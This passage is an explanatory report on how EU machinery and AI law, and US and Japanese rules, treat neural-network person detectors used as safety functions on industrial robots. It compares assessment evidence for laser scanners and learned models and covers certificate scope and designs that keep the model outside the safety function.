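The European Commission is writing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 an expert group endorsed the first four chapters, which cover protection against tampering, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The draft chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October, although the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had planned first texts for January 2026. Manufacturers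 may have to choose a procedure before that chapter appears.

Four industry associations asked for the two machine-learning categories to be postponed, according to IBF Solutions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) counters that notified bodies can qualify without harmonised standards. Accreditors review each body's procedures and staff competence and have it demonstrate its work on test models. These checks show that a body can carry out an assessment, but two competent bodies could still demand different evidence for the same detector. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without postponing either category.

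### Machinery and the AI Act

That amendment changed how the regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A has to meet the Act's own requirements on subjects such as training data, human oversight and robustness. Most of those requirements do not apply directly to products under Section B, and the product law has to include equivalents.

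The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it can adopt under powers granted by an existing law. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and will also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that, until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

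Supporters of the move say it removes duplication. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The reduction in work may be modest. According to Launer and Karrasch, the AI Act already let manufacturers keep a single technical file, and machinery law already determined the assessment procedure. The clearer benefit is that engineers will have one set of requirements to interpret.

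The argument that the move to Section B leaves a gap is based on timing. For more than 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but not the AI Act's detailed ones on matters such as training data. The move is not the only cause, because the same amendment delayed the AI Act's rules for AI in products until August 2028.

The move makes the requirements depend on the Commission. Under Section A, they would have started automatically. Now the Commission has to write them into delegated acts, and the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, a period they can extend to four months. If the acts are late or weak, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in their place. EUROGIP likewise says that the move's real effect depends on what the acts contain.

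The dispute about frozen models could widen the gap. The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a robot maker's own frozen detector does not require that assessment, it could also fall outside the new AI requirements. The European Commission lists a vision system that detects people as an example of an AI safety function in machinery, but such a system is high-risk only if the third-party assessment condition is also met.

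### Evidence for a scanner and for a neural network

For a conventional sensor such as a laser scanner, an assessor can start with the hardware architecture. Under ISO 13849-1, a common design for performance level d (PL d) is Category 3, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function. Designers usually use two channels that check each other. They also score the design against a checklist of causes that could disable both channels, such as overheating, and it must score at least 65 out of 100.

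The manufacturer then calculates a failure rate. If one channel fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, its rate is 1.14 failures per million hours, slightly too high for PL d. If built-in tests catch 90% of those failures and stop the robot in time, the rate falls to 0.11 per million hours, which is within the limit even without the second channel.

A laboratory also type-tests a sample using the IEC 61496 standards for protective sensors. A laser scanner has to detect a black test piece that reflects only about 2% of the light, and it has to keep working under interfering light, heat and vibration. Larger or brighter objects generally return more light, so a scanner that detects this test piece should also detect a worker's leg.

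The hardware evidence is equally useful for the computer that runs a neural network, but it does not show whether the network recognises people. The assessor has no equivalent of the black test piece for checking that. A network that detects workers in black and in white may miss one in a patterned jacket, and nobody can list the hardest cases in advance. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021) notes that even the designers of such a system often cannot explain its behaviour afterwards. An assessor who finds one miss may therefore be unable to tell how many similar ones remain.

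Laboratory tests are too short to make up for this. If the network detects all of 10,000 varied reaches into the robot's path in a laboratory test, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 0.03% of reaches. At 60 reaches an hour, that is 0.018 misses an hour, or 18,000 times the PL d limit if each miss counts as a dangerous failure. The assessor also has to rely on other evidence, such as how the developers chose the data, what happens after a miss and whether an independent device also protects the worker.

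### What a certificate covers

Camera systems can obtain safety certificates. Pilz's SafetyEYE, a three-camera system from the 2000s, was suitable for functions up to PL d, but it responded to any object that entered a protected zone, so it did not have to recognise people.

None of the three learned person detectors described earlier is a certified product, and it is unclear whether any supplier has a certificate for a neural network that decides on its own when an industrial robot must stop.

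The certificate behind a "PL d" label on a product that contains a neural network may cover only the processor, or a conventional monitor that works alongside the network. A certificate for the processor would remain valid even if the network never recognised a person lying on the floor. Buyers therefore need to check which safety function the certificate names and under what conditions. A useful claim would state the distances, lighting, postures and clothing for which the network detects people, and how often it may miss them.

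### The United States and Japan

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's compulsory assessment for learned safety components. The national robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary and adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no robot-specific standard. It applies general rules on guarding machines and isolating their energy supply, along with every employer's duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. An inspector can use R15.06 as evidence that a hazard was recognised and that a remedy existed.

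An employer can therefore introduce a learned detector without waiting for a notified body, but must defend that decision if someone is hurt. The supplier's test results matter a great deal then, and the employer may never have seen them.

Compulsory assessment can keep a technology out of use if no organisation will carry it out. In 1988 OSHA allowed mechanical presses to start automatically when a sensor detected that the operator's hands were clear, provided that an approved third party validated the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on that role, so factories could not use the technology. The EU could have a similar problem if too few notified bodies are willing to assess neural networks.

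Japan also places most of the responsibility on employers. They must use a fence or another safeguard where an industrial robot could endanger workers. Robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less are exempt. Since a labour ministry notice of December 2013, people may work beside a larger robot without a fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger is gone, or if the installation meets ISO 10218. As in the United States, the employer must judge whether evidence about a neural network is good enough.

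### Keeping the model outside the safety function

In industry, the neural network usually controls the task, and conventional devices provide the protection. In a packing cell, a learned model can choose how to move a bag while a certified scanner and safety controller limit the arm's speed and stop it when someone comes too close. The assessor can then examine the scanner, the controller and the stopping distance by established methods, assuming that the model may command any movement the controller permits.

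This also simplifies the legal position in the EU, because the two machine-learning categories include only systems that ensure safety functions. Under the AI Act's new definition, a model meant solely to improve performance or convenience does not perform a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, even if it is described as a productivity tool. The scanner therefore has to protect the worker whatever the model does, and the model must not be able to change the scanner's zones or delay its stop signal.

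A learned detector can still help from outside the safety function by making the robot more cautious. If it recognises a worker 3 m away, it can slow the arm early so that the scanner rarely has to trigger an abrupt stop. If the detector misses her, the scanner still stops the arm at the required distance.

Letting a scanner override the network loses some of the productivity that made learned detection attractive. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, the best networks saved about four seconds per task compared with a scanner, probably because they let the robot move faster near a thigh than near a head. If the scanner can override the network, the robot has to slow down for both. To recover those four seconds, the manufacturer would have to let the network relax a safety limit, which would make the network part of the safety function again.
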